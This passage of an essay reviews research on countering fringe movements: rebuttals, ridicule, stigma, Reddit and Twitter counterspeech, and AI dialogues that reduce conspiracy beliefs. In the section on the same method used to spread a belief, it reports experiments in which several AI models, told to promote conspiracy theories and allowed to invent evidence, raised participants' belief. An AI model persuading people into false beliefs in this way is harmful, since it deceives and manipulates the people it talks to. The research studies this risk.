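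Participants tended to rate the factual comments as the most informative and trustworthy, but no kind of comment changed the video's effect. The video had hardly any effect to undo, so this result does not show that replies are useless. Most participants already thought highly of science, and the influencer mainly made them think poorly of him. A sample of his subscribers might have reacted very differently. Still, Schmid and Betsch's participants heard a prepared scientist reply at length, and there is little reason to assume a few lines under a video would do as much good.

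Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, collected Twitter replies to a question popular among people who reject evolution: if humans evolved from monkeys, why are there still monkeys? Some replies explained the mistake directly, while others copied the form of the question, such as by asking why there are still Europeans if Americans came from Europe. Both Americans who accepted evolution and those who denied it rated the direct explanations as clearer and more persuasive, but these ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Tone seems to matter less, judging by *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*.

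*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* summarises guidance from the World Health Organization's European office for people who face vaccine deniers in public. The office recommends rebutting misinformation with facts or by exposing the technique behind it, without giving the denier centre stage. A critic can do both by replying to the claim where people already see it and declining to organise a bigger event around the person who made it.

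### From vaccines to forecasts

All of these experiments measured people's reactions almost immediately. Bolet and Foos told participants the truth about the activists' claims as soon as they had answered the questions, to avoid leaving them misinformed, so the study could not measure how long the effects lasted. The comparison between a debate and an unanswered speech stays the same if listeners forget the speaker and the reply at the same rate, but debates look worse if they remember a vivid claim and forget the dull answer. The experiments on corrections by Ecker and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, since a one-word correction of a trivial claim still worked a week later.

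The clips were also short, and Schmid and Betsch's denier made two arguments and then let the scientist answer them. A real opponent interrupts, responds to the rebuttal and raises new claims that the critic has not prepared for. Guillaume Verdon's interviews and debates about e/acc can last for hours, and listeners may grow fond of a speaker or tire of him in that time, so the effect of a three-hour podcast can't be estimated by scaling up the effect of a two-minute clip.

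A more serious problem is that the central disagreement about AI is over the size of a future risk. Topic rebuttals should work against accelerationists' mistakes about physics or the history of arms control about as well as they work against claims about vaccines. But a critic arguing about the size of the risk can cite forecasts and nothing like a vaccine's safety record, and these experiments give little idea of how an audience would respond.

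The objection about false balance is also weaker here. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so a debate with one guest on each side may give a fair picture of expert opinion. In Koehler's experiment, opposing comments did little harm when the experts were divided. But few people openly defend the view that AI should replace humanity, so a debate between one successionist and one opponent would make that view look as common as its opposite. Critics can try to limit perceived support for the most extreme accelerationist ideas by choosing which question to debate, even if they cannot choose their opponent.

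Technique rebuttals are attractive in an argument about the future because they need no settled answer. When an accelerationist says that any regulation must lead to world government, a critic can point out that he has left out everything in between. But accelerationists can use technique rebuttals too. Andreessen in effect complains that the precautionary principle sets an impossible expectation, since nobody can prove a new technology safe before using it. Schmid and Betsch tested technique rebuttals only when the people making them had the evidence on their side, so their experiments could not test whether listeners can tell a fair accusation of trickery from an unfair one when the facts are still in dispute.

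## Ridicule and stigma

A critic who finds an opponent absurd may prefer mockery to rebuttal. Mockery takes less preparation and, unlike a ban, can be used by anyone. If enough people mock a movement for long enough, it acquires a stigma, meaning that others think less of people simply for belonging to it.

Critics who ridicule a movement hope to deter outsiders from joining and to make its leaders look too foolish to follow. Fringe beliefs do carry a stigma. In experiments described in *The Dual Impact of Believing and Spreading Conspiracy Theories*, participants judged people who engaged with conspiracy theories more negatively and were less willing to have contact with them. *Conspiracy beliefs prospectively predict health behavior and well-being during a pandemic* found that people who believed more conspiracy theories in April 2020 were more likely to report that December that others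 had cut them off over their opinions about the coronavirus.

It is harder to show that stigma puts people off. *Call it a conspiracy* cites surveys in which more than half of Americans accepted at least one conspiracy theory from a list, although television comedians have mocked such beliefs for years. Without that mockery, though, even more people might believe them.

The most popular success story about ridicule again involves the Ku Klux Klan. In the 1940s the writer Stetson Kennedy publicised the Klan's secret handshakes and passwords, some of them through the *Superman* radio serial. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) repeats a claim that recruitment fell to zero within two weeks, but gives no source. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who had made Kennedy's story famous in *Freakonomics*, wrote in 2006 that he had embellished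 his part in it. The story is even weaker evidence for ridicule than the 1921 exposé is for silence.

Mockery can also help a movement. Comedians who joke about an obscure group have to explain what it believes for the audience to get the joke, which introduces the idea to new people. The joke may also make the idea look popular, because comedians rarely mock beliefs that nobody holds. The hostile interview with Tommy Robinson similarly made his views look popular.

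Members may also adopt the insult. In September 2016 Hillary Clinton said that half of Donald Trump's supporters belonged in a "basket of deplorables". Some supporters printed the word on T-shirts, and a group of them held a "DeploraBall" on the eve of his inauguration. The insult gave people who had little else in common a shared name and joke. A group that enjoys provoking people has even less to fear from ridicule. If Guillaume Verdon is right that Twitter once rewarded every kind of engagement, mocking his persona helped him as much as praising it.

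### An experiment with lizard people

Orosz and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on ridicule in late 2014, with 813 Hungarians from an internet panel. Participants first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that Jews secretly control the world, that bankers exploit Hungary and that the European Union is a useless oppressor. They rated their agreement with eight statements on these themes, then each heard one of four further recordings and rated the statements again.

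One of the four recordings was a weather forecast. Another answered the speech with figures and pointed out its contradictions. A third attacked the same flaws but ridiculed people who believe such things, including those who think lizard people run the world. The fourth encouraged empathy with the Jews accused in the speech by comparing them with the persecuted early Christians.

Ridicule lowered the combined ratings by roughly 3 points on a scale from 8 to 88, and rational argument lowered them by slightly more. The appeal to empathy lowered them by about 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the forecast did not change them.

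Orosz and colleagues also compared the groups' final ratings without adjusting for their starting ratings. The ridicule group finished 0.20 standard deviations below the forecast group, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if ridicule had no effect. The rational group finished 0.27 below, a gap less likely to arise by chance. The change in each person's ratings is a more sensitive measure because people's first and final ratings were very closely related, and by that measure ridicule and argument did about equally well.

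The researchers think ridicule works by making listeners distance themselves from believers. Hardly anyone wants to be laughed at, so a listener who half believes in a plot hears its believers mocked and decides that he isn't one of them. Rational argument, in their view, instead weakens the link between the accused and the accusation. But the recording that mocked believers also exposed contradictions in the speech, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the jokes added. A comedian who calls a conspiracy theorist an idiot without giving a reason may achieve less.

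Orosz and colleagues excluded 104 people who did not listen to the end. The ridicule group still had 178 people, about as many as the other groups, which suggests that the exclusions did not make ridicule look more effective by removing offended believers. The researchers found no sign that strong believers reacted differently from weak ones. The study measured effects only in the minutes after a recording, in a sample of ordinary internet users, few of whom are likely to have belonged to any conspiracist group.

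### Ridicule compared with other methods

*The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, pooled experiments covering 56 samples and 27,996 people. The interventions reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. That would be about 4 points out of a possible 80 on the Hungarian scale, so the effect of ridicule there was close to average.

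In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, Stasielowicz said that checking a theory's specific dates, quotations and numbers tends to work better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism. He added that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking, and that a bad intervention can be worse than none.

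His advice is sensible, but the comparison with ridicule probably rests on very little evidence. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies found in a June 2021 search, and only the Hungarian one tested ridicule. Experiments on fact-checking are far more common. Stasielowicz also judged 82% of the studies he pooled to be at high risk of bias, partly because people who hear arguments against a conspiracy theory can usually guess what the researcher hopes they will say.

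A critic can also try to stigmatise a claim by labelling it. O’Mahony and colleagues include three comparisons in which researchers called a claim a "conspiracy theory", and the label made no significant difference to belief in any of them. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews*, an analysis of internet comments, describes commenters who defended such theories at length while objecting to the term, which many called a slur used to silence dissent. The label evidently leads people to argue about the term, which they can do without reconsidering the claim.

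### Insults and satire

Mockery is often hostile, and many critics worry that hostility will put off their audience. Philipp Schmid and Benedikt Werner tested this in four experiments with 3,226 Americans, reported in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*. Participants read an invented social media exchange about a vaccine or genetically modified food. Someone spread misinformation, and in most versions an advocate for science replied. The hostile versions of each side's comments kept the same arguments but added swear words, insults and capital letters.

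The table gives the combined results for readers' attitudes and intentions towards the vaccine or the food, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Polite reply, compared with no reply | 0.53 better | 0.42 better |
| Hostile reply, compared with no reply | 0.39 better | 0.34 better |
| Hostile reply, compared with polite reply | 0.13 worse | 0.08 worse (may be chance) |

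A rude reply had about three quarters or more of the benefit of a polite one, and it made little difference whether the other side had been rude first. But readers rated the rude advocate's contribution as much less competent, by 0.80 standard deviations. That matters little to an anonymous account that argues once, and matters more to a researcher who hopes to advise a government. Rudeness also gives the researcher no advantage, since polite replies persuaded at least as well.

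Satire may hurt its target more than direct criticism does. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) describes experiments by Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker. They showed more than 1,300 people a video that either parodied or directly criticised one of 20 famous men. Viewers found both kinds of video equally critical but rated the men's reputations lower after the parodies. Satirical headlines also did more damage than critical ones, even when the target was an invented person.

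Jazaieri and Rucker attribute satire's extra damage to dehumanisation. In one experiment, people who saw a satirical headline about the football manager José Mourinho rated him less capable of thought, intention and feeling than people who saw a critical headline. In another, participants watched a clip about Kevin Burns, a former head of the e-cigarette company Juul. Among those who then imagined a pleasant conversation with him, satire hurt him no more than direct criticism did. If this explanation is right, mockery should do the most damage to someone the audience knows only from the mockery, and much less to a podcast host whose fans listen to him for three hours a week.

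These experiments measured what people thought of the target, which may differ from what they thought of his ideas. Robinson's interviews damaged his reputation, but the unchallenged version still made his claims more popular. A parody that discredits a movement's spokesman could leave the audience just as receptive to the next one.

Boukes and Hameleers (2023), in *Fighting lies with facts or humor*, measured belief directly. They showed 849 people false information about crime rates, followed by either an ordinary or a satirical fact-check. Both reduced agreement with the false claims about equally. The ordinary fact-check worked especially well on people who already agreed with it, while satire worked whether or not people agreed. This favours satire, because critics most want to reach the people who disagree. But neither reduced people's dislike of their political opponents, and under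 some conditions satire increased it.

The effect of ridicule may also depend on who delivers it. Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, played 723 people recordings of a scientist talking about renewable energy, some with gentle or harsh satire. The satire made the scientist seem more aggressive, and people who perceived more aggression trusted the scientist less. Audiences expect comedians to be unkind, and comedians have no reputation for fairness to protect. Other research, reported in The Psychologist, found that people viewed critics who used satire more favourably than they viewed gossips, and Jazaieri and Rucker worry that satire is harder for its target to answer. A target who objects to a joke risks seeming humourless.

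### The people being laughed at

Nearly all of these experiments measured effects on onlookers. A movement's members have friends in it and have often already suffered for their views, so a joke that embarrasses an onlooker may only annoy them.

The best direct test is a 2021 field experiment by Dominik Hangartner and colleagues on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. The researchers replied to some with humour, to others with a warning that friends and family might see the post, and to others with an appeal to empathy for the people it attacked, and did not reply to the rest. Over the next four weeks, humour had no consistent effect, but users who received the appeal to empathy posted slightly less hate and were more likely to delete old posts.

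This is nearly the opposite of the Hungarian result, in which ridicule changed beliefs and empathy didn't. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The Hungarian recordings were about Jews and bankers in general, whereas the Twitter replies went to people who had just insulted somebody. Hangartner's team measured posts, and a user can stop posting abuse without thinking any better of foreigners. Still, a later study, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, also found that appeals to empathy reduced hate speech. For people already taking part, the evidence is better for empathy than for jokes.

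*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a 2023 preprint, analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter from 2015 onwards. Some involved Reconquista Germanica, an organised far-right group that swarmed political threads. Its opponents included Reconquista Internet, which the satirist Jan Böhmermann launched on his television programme in 2018. Discussions with more sarcasm later contained less hate, especially when Reconquista Germanica was present, but a single sarcastic reply did not reliably make the next message less hateful.

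One explanation is that raiders enjoy outrage and get bored when people laugh at them. They may then have left to raid another thread, which would make the discussion more pleasant without changing anyone's mind. The researchers also observed discussions rather than assigning sarcasm at random, so people may have joked more in threads that were already calming down. Plain opinions without insults, even when they contained no facts, were followed by the least hate, toxicity and extremity.

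Few researchers have asked former members what they thought of the mockery. Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025), in *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, interviewed four people who had left online conspiracist communities. One recalled being frustrated that people who debunked the flat-earth theory "would just laugh at them". Matthias and colleagues conclude that mockery is ineffective, but four interviews cannot establish that. The person frustrated by the laughter did eventually leave, and people who left because of mockery may not have volunteered to discuss it with a psychologist.

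The interviews do suggest how stigma could keep people in a movement. Participants said they were lonely when they found the videos, and that the community gave them an identity and company. If relatives and colleagues respond by cutting a believer off, the movement becomes the only company he has, and leaving it becomes harder. Part of this has some experimental support. O'Mahony and colleagues list two comparisons in which people became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about political events after researchers made them feel left out. In the membership equation, stigma would then lower both the share who join and the share who leave, much as resentment of a ban might.

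### Parties labelled extremist

Political parties offer evidence on a larger scale, because voters decide by secret ballot whether to support a stigmatised party. Joost van Spanje and Rachid Azrout concluded in *Tainted Love* (2019) that stigmatising news coverage of a party reduces its electoral support. This fits the laboratory results on onlookers, since most voters know a party mainly through the news.

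Official condemnation may work differently. In January 2009 a Dutch court ordered the prosecution of Geert Wilders, leader of the anti-immigration Party for Freedom, for inciting hatred against Muslims. Van Spanje and Claes de Vreese estimated that the decision raised his party's support by one to five percentage points among voters moderately in favour of ethnic minorities assimilating into Dutch culture, though not among the electorate as a whole. A prosecution brings heavy coverage and lets a politician say the establishment wants to silence him. It also keeps his favourite subject in the news. More coverage of terrorism helped UKIP in much the same way.

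Belgium shows how hard it is to judge the effect of stigma from election results. Since 1989, the other Flemish parties have refused to govern with the far-right Vlaams Blok, a boycott they call the *cordon sanitaire*. In April 2004 a court found that organisations belonging to the party had broken the law against racism. Two months later the party won 24% of the vote for the Flemish parliament, its best result until then. It was later renamed Vlaams Belang. Its share fell to 6% in 2014, when a more respectable nationalist party attracted many of its voters, and recovered to 18% in 2019.

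The boycott was in force throughout, so it can't explain the fall or the recovery. It did keep the party out of the regional government, even when almost a quarter of voters supported the party. Stigma among politicians can therefore limit a movement's influence without limiting its membership, and limiting influence may be more valuable when a few decisions matter most.

### When people learn that others agree

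A stigma depends on what people think others think. Someone deciding whether to voice an unpopular opinion faces a cost that can be written roughly as:

expected cost = chance that a listener disapproves × how much disapproval hurts

Suppose a person would lose 10 units of comfort if he met with disapproval, and speaking his mind is worth 5 units to him. If he believes that 30% of people agree with him and that everyone else would disapprove, his expected loss is 7, so he keeps quiet. If he learns that 60% agree, his expected loss falls to 4 and he speaks, even though his opinion and the pain of disapproval have not changed. Once he speaks, other people revise their own estimates of how many agree, and some of them may speak too.

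Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin tested this idea around the 2016 US presidential election. Two weeks before the vote, they recruited about 450 people from states that Trump was almost certain to win, and asked whether they would authorise a one-dollar donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Some believed their choice was completely anonymous, while others knew that a researcher might contact them about it. In the first group 54% agreed to the donation, compared with 34% in the second. More than a third of those willing to donate anonymously seem to have held back out of embarrassment when they could be contacted.

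The researchers had told another group beforehand that Trump was certain to win their state. In that group, 47% agreed in private and 46% when someone might find out, so the embarrassment had almost disappeared. People had learned from the message that their neighbours were likely to share their view. It had not made them more hostile to immigration, since private donations did not rise. When the researchers repeated the experiment after Trump's victory, the gap between private and public responses had closed even among people who received no such message.

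Other votes seem to have had similar effects. Vicente Valentim found that once a radical-right party had entered parliament, voters became more willing to admit in surveys that they had supported it. Facundo Albornoz, Jake Bradley and Silvia Sonderegger found that hate crime rose more after the Brexit referendum in areas that had voted to remain in the European Union. This makes sense because Brexit supporters in those areas discovered that their opinions were much more common in the country than they had supposed, whereas those in strongly pro-Brexit towns learned little about their neighbours' views.

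This kind of stigma can seem stable for years and then collapse within a week, because people have hidden their opinions without changing them. Critics also have a reason to be careful with alarming statistics, since warning that a movement has millions of secret sympathisers may rouse its opponents but also lets the sympathisers know that many others share their views.

Ridicule could embarrass few AI engineers out of wanting faster progress, because their investors and some government officials openly want it too. It could have more effect on the view that AI should replace humanity, which few people openly defend. But if people believe a critic who claims that half of Silicon Valley privately holds that view, those who do hold it could find it easier to say so.

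## Direct contact with members and sympathisers

Critics usually aim rebuttals and jokes at an audience, but they can also talk directly to the people who hold the belief. They hope that talking with members will raise the share who leave in the membership equation, and that talking with sympathisers will lower the share who join. However, the member may be more persuasive than the critic.

### When a fringe member replies to a stranger

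Members of fringe communities on Reddit also post in its ordinary forums, where they meet outsiders. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested in *Stranger Danger!* whether these encounters bring in recruits. They studied three communities that Reddit eventually banned: r/Incels, r/The_Donald and r/GenderCritical, a feminist forum known for harassing transgender women. They counted anyone with more than five comments in one of these communities as a member, then looked for replies that members made elsewhere on Reddit to people who had never posted in the member's community.

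The people who received replies may have been likely recruits anyway. A lonely young man who complains about dating is more likely than most to get a reply from an incel, and also more likely to find r/Incels by himself. To account for this, the researchers estimated the chance that a fringe member would answer each comment, based on the comment's wording, how busy the discussion was, how much its author had posted in the previous eight weeks, and how closely the author's usual forums resembled the fringe community. They then paired each person who received a reply with someone who had an almost equal chance of getting one but didn't, and who had commented in the same subreddit in the same week. This produced 82,725 pairs. The researchers then checked who posted in the fringe community over the next eight weeks.

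| Community | Rise in joining after a member's reply | Further rise if the reply was toxic | Newcomers who joined because of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Incels | 4.2 percentage points | 5.8 points | 7.2% |
| r/GenderCritical | 2.4 points | 4.2 points | 3.1% |
| r/The_Donald | 2.2 points | 6.1 points | 2.3% |

For every 1,000 people who received a reply from an r/Incels member, about 42 more later posted there than would have without the reply. Most newcomers still arrived by other routes (last column).

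Russo and his co-authors repeated the analysis with members of r/NBA, r/climatechange and r/leagueoflegends, a video game forum. Replies from these members raised the rate of joining their forums by at most half a point, and the overall effects were not statistically significant. Perhaps basketball fans already know where to discuss basketball, while someone who gets a strange reply from an incel may click on his profile to see which forums he uses.

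Pairing can account only for differences that researchers measure. The r/Incels result would hold even if an unmeasured difference doubled one person's odds of receiving a reply. For r/GenderCritical, an unmeasured difference that raised those odds by about a third could make the effect indistinguishable from chance. In a stricter test, the researchers compared only comments that consisted of the same link and nothing else. Across the three communities, the effect was 1.3 points, smaller than before but still clearly above zero.

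"Joining" meant posting or commenting once, which is a weak sign of membership. Someone insulted by a Trump supporter might visit r/The_Donald to insult him back, and the study would count this as recruitment. Angry visits could explain part of the effect of toxic replies, but probably not all of it, because people who got replies in left-leaning subreddits, where a Trump supporter or an incel would presumably annoy them most, became less likely to post in r/The_Donald or r/Incels as a result. Replies from r/Incels members had their largest effect, about 15 points, in some right-leaning subreddits.

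Fringe members sent all of these replies, so the study doesn't show what happens when an outsider starts the argument. Its findings give critics reason to worry about members entering ordinary forums, but don't show that critics should avoid answering them.

### Outsiders who argue back

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, came closer to the critic's situation. They studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful subreddits contained hate speech. They matched similar newcomers into 16,513 groups of three, in which one had received no reply, one counterspeech (a reply opposing the hate), and one some other reply. They then checked whether each newcomer posted again in a different discussion in the same subreddit.

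In hateful forums, counterspeech made newcomers about 2 percentage points less likely to come back, while a hateful reply made them about 3 points more likely to return. Hateful replies there are often a way of welcoming people. If critics stay away, newcomers hear only from people who encourage them.

The critics' replies were 88% more toxic than replies in the same subreddits that contained neither hate speech nor counterspeech. Toxic counterspeech attracted more toxic answers, but the data were too noisy to show whether it drove newcomers away. Hickey and colleagues also point out that someone who stops posting may have found a friendlier place to post the same opinions.

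Researchers can be more confident that a reply caused a change if they choose at random whom to answer. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) did this in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, the Twitter experiment in which appeals to empathy worked better than jokes. Each user received one public reply from an account with about 100 followers. One appeal to empathy was that such language really hurts African Americans.

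Over the next four weeks, users who received an appeal to empathy sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than users who received no reply. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. But they sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the proportion that were xenophobic did not fall reliably, so the drop in xenophobic tweets may only reflect less tweeting overall. After the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, none of these results was statistically significant by itself, although together they were unlikely to be due to chance.

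A larger follow-up, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, covered 2,102 users who had sent xenophobic tweets. The researchers asked some senders to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it insulted, or to remember being attacked on Twitter. They told others how a friend from that group felt. Of the users who received one of these replies, 8.7% deleted the tweet, compared with 6.6% after simple disapproval and 5.1% after no reply. The replies did not reliably reduce the share of hate in later tweets. Of the senders who answered, 13 apologised, 180 repeated the hate or attacked the researchers' account, and 225 did neither.

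The replies may have had more effect on bystanders. Xenophobic tweets that received an appeal to the sender's empathy averaged 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 for tweets that received no reply. Deletions could explain only a small part of this gap. The result is only borderline significant, but if it holds up, a critic can reduce the encouragement a hateful message gets without persuading its author.

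Critics may also do better in organised groups. The review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes a study in which organised counterspeech could be effective but individual efforts sometimes led to more hate.

### An argument about the believer's own reasons

The Twitter replies were single prepared messages, so they could not respond to what each recipient thought. A critic who wants to answer a believer's reasons has to find out what they are and know enough to rebut them. Few people can do this for the Kennedy assassination, let alone for every conspiracy theory.

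Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model from OpenAI, could talk people out of conspiracy theories. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and rated their confidence in the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI received these answers and tried to change their minds over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

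Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the conversation in the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group scored below 50 on the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not faded two months later. The original manuscript covered 2,190 believers across the two experiments. The later data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, includes 2,044 with complete answers and still reports a fall of about 20%.

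The AI did not talk people out of their beliefs indiscriminately, since belief did not reliably fall among the few participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

The effect was 1.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second, much larger than the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found across earlier interventions. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the analysis included only people who started above 50. Their ratings varied less than the general public's would, so the same change in points equals more standard deviations. Even so, a fall of 12 to 17 points is large for eight minutes of conversation.

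Many psychologists had thought evidence could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a need, such as a wish to feel in control. Costello and colleagues argue that earlier rebuttals failed because they addressed a theory in general and missed the believer's particular reasons. In their study, belief fell less among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. It fell by about 6 points more than in the control group, and the true effect could have been close to zero.

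The researchers tested paid survey-takers, not people active in conspiracist groups. The cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar argued in Nautilus that information alone is unlikely to have a large effect on a belief that ties someone to a family or community. Costello accepted that a chatbot will not always win over true believers. Someone may lose confidence in a theory but stay in the group for the company, which is one reason recovery forums such as r/exredpill might offer something an argument can't.

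Some evidence suggests that beliefs bound up with identity can still change. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that AI conversations reduced belief in theories that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. But none of these studies measured whether people left a movement. After the conversations in Costello's second experiment, participants were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but not reliably less willing to join a protest supporting it.

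### Why the conversations work

In *Just the facts* (2025), the same team tried eight versions of the experiment on 1,297 people. The conversations still worked when the AI was brief, when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. They stopped working only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using counter-evidence.

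Research on doorstep conversations seems to suggest the opposite. In 2020 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three experiments in which campaigners spoke to American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first, arguments alone had no measurable effect on attitudes to immigrants. When campaigners also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters, hostility fell by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

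The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of opinion. Whether the CIA killed Kennedy is a question of fact, so a believer who learns that a piece of evidence is false has a reason to reconsider, but dislike of immigrants may not depend on any particular fact. A critic would do well to find out which kind of opinion they are facing before choosing between evidence and stories.

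Conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points more than an irrelevant chat did, and by about 6 points more than a written list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, it relied less on evidence and more on open questions and advice to be cautious.

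Evidence is mixed on whether these conversations make people less conspiratorial in general. People who had discussed the Trump shooting were less likely to suspect a cover-up when another gunman targeted him two months later. Discussing the Kirk killing did not reliably reduce conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church soon afterwards.

Tailored conversation may not always work better than ordinary information. In a trial with parents deciding about the HPV vaccine (*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, 2025), those who used chatbots were not reliably more interested in follow-up material than those who read public health materials. If most people have similar worries about a vaccine, a good leaflet can address those worries without a conversation.

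### Whether people would rather hear it from a human

The AI may have succeeded because people find it easier to admit a mistake to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. An AI wrote the messages in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on average, and what participants were told made no reliable difference.

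*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) got a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom.

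Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human. If these people were also harder to persuade, excluding them would have exaggerated the advantage of the human label. They resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief, but nobody measured how suspicious they were by nature. The researchers suggest that people may care more about the source when discussing their health, or may have become warier of AI since the earlier study.

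Neither study tested a real human's arguments. Boissin and colleagues think a human who could produce the same facts as calmly would do equally well, but doubt that many could. A critic might combine the advantages of an AI and a human by using the AI to prepare and then having the conversation in person, though neither study tested this.

### The same method used to spread a belief

An AI that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told an AI to argue for or against it.

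The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as the version without safeguards.

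Arguing against a theory had some advantages over arguing for it. It changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of participants, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. When the AI promoted a theory and later corrected its false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But they heard the correction immediately and from the same source, whereas someone who meets a recruiter online may never hear one.

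The researchers also told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Its attempts to promote a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its attempts to debunk one still lowered belief by 11.0. Sometimes it began promoting a theory, came to facts that contradicted it and ended up arguing against it. But it could still mislead people by making true statements without their context. A persuasive conversation is therefore not good evidence that the persuader is right, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

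The last experiment used four leading models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers have since released newer models, so this ranking may be out of date. GPT-5.2's results still show that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

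People were more careful about what they would say in public. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22. When the AI promoted a theory, the proportion willing to post in support rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. Even people whose belief didn't fall became less willing to share the theory. A private conversation can therefore reduce a movement's reach without reducing agreement with it, at least when the belief is embarrassing to hold.

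### Public argument and private conversation

The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much privacy alone contributes. The table compares the main kinds of exchange.

| Exchange | Who is listening | Length | Answers the person's own reasons? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic reply on Twitter | Anyone | One message | No | Deletions rise from 5.1% to 8.7% |
| Counterspeech to a Reddit newcomer | Mostly the movement's followers | One reply or more | Sometimes | About 2 points fewer newcomers return |
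| Doorstep talk with stories | Usually nobody else | Several minutes | Yes | Hostility falls by 0.08 standard deviations |
| Chat with an AI | Nobody else | About eight minutes in the first study | Yes | Belief falls by 7 to 17 points |

A member who concedes a point in public may lose standing with friends who are watching. Hickey and colleagues studied newcomers partly because newcomers have less of a reputation to protect than established members. In private, a member can express a doubt and take it back the next day. The critic also has time to ask what the member actually believes, though *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) suggests that tailoring a reply to the person can help in public as well.

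A public reply can reach more people than a private conversation. Moving 200 readers by a tenth of a point each would add up to 20 points, more than moving one believer by 12. But such small changes may not stop anyone from joining, while a 12-point change could be enough to make a wavering member leave. When a member is addressing a crowd, a critic can probably achieve more by addressing the crowd too, and a private message has a better chance of persuading the member after the crowd has gone.

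The main weakness of private conversation is that it takes so many conversations. The hypothetical movement with 10,000 members was growing by 200 a month. If one in 20 conversations persuaded a member to leave who would otherwise have stayed, critics would have to talk to 4,000 members a month just to stop the growth. An AI could easily hold that many conversations, but the members would have to agree to take part without being paid.

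Reaching large numbers of people matters less with AI accelerationists if a few hundred engineers, investors and officials make most of the important decisions. A critic could talk to many of them in person. Many will know more about AI than the critic does, so they may well change the critic's mind instead.

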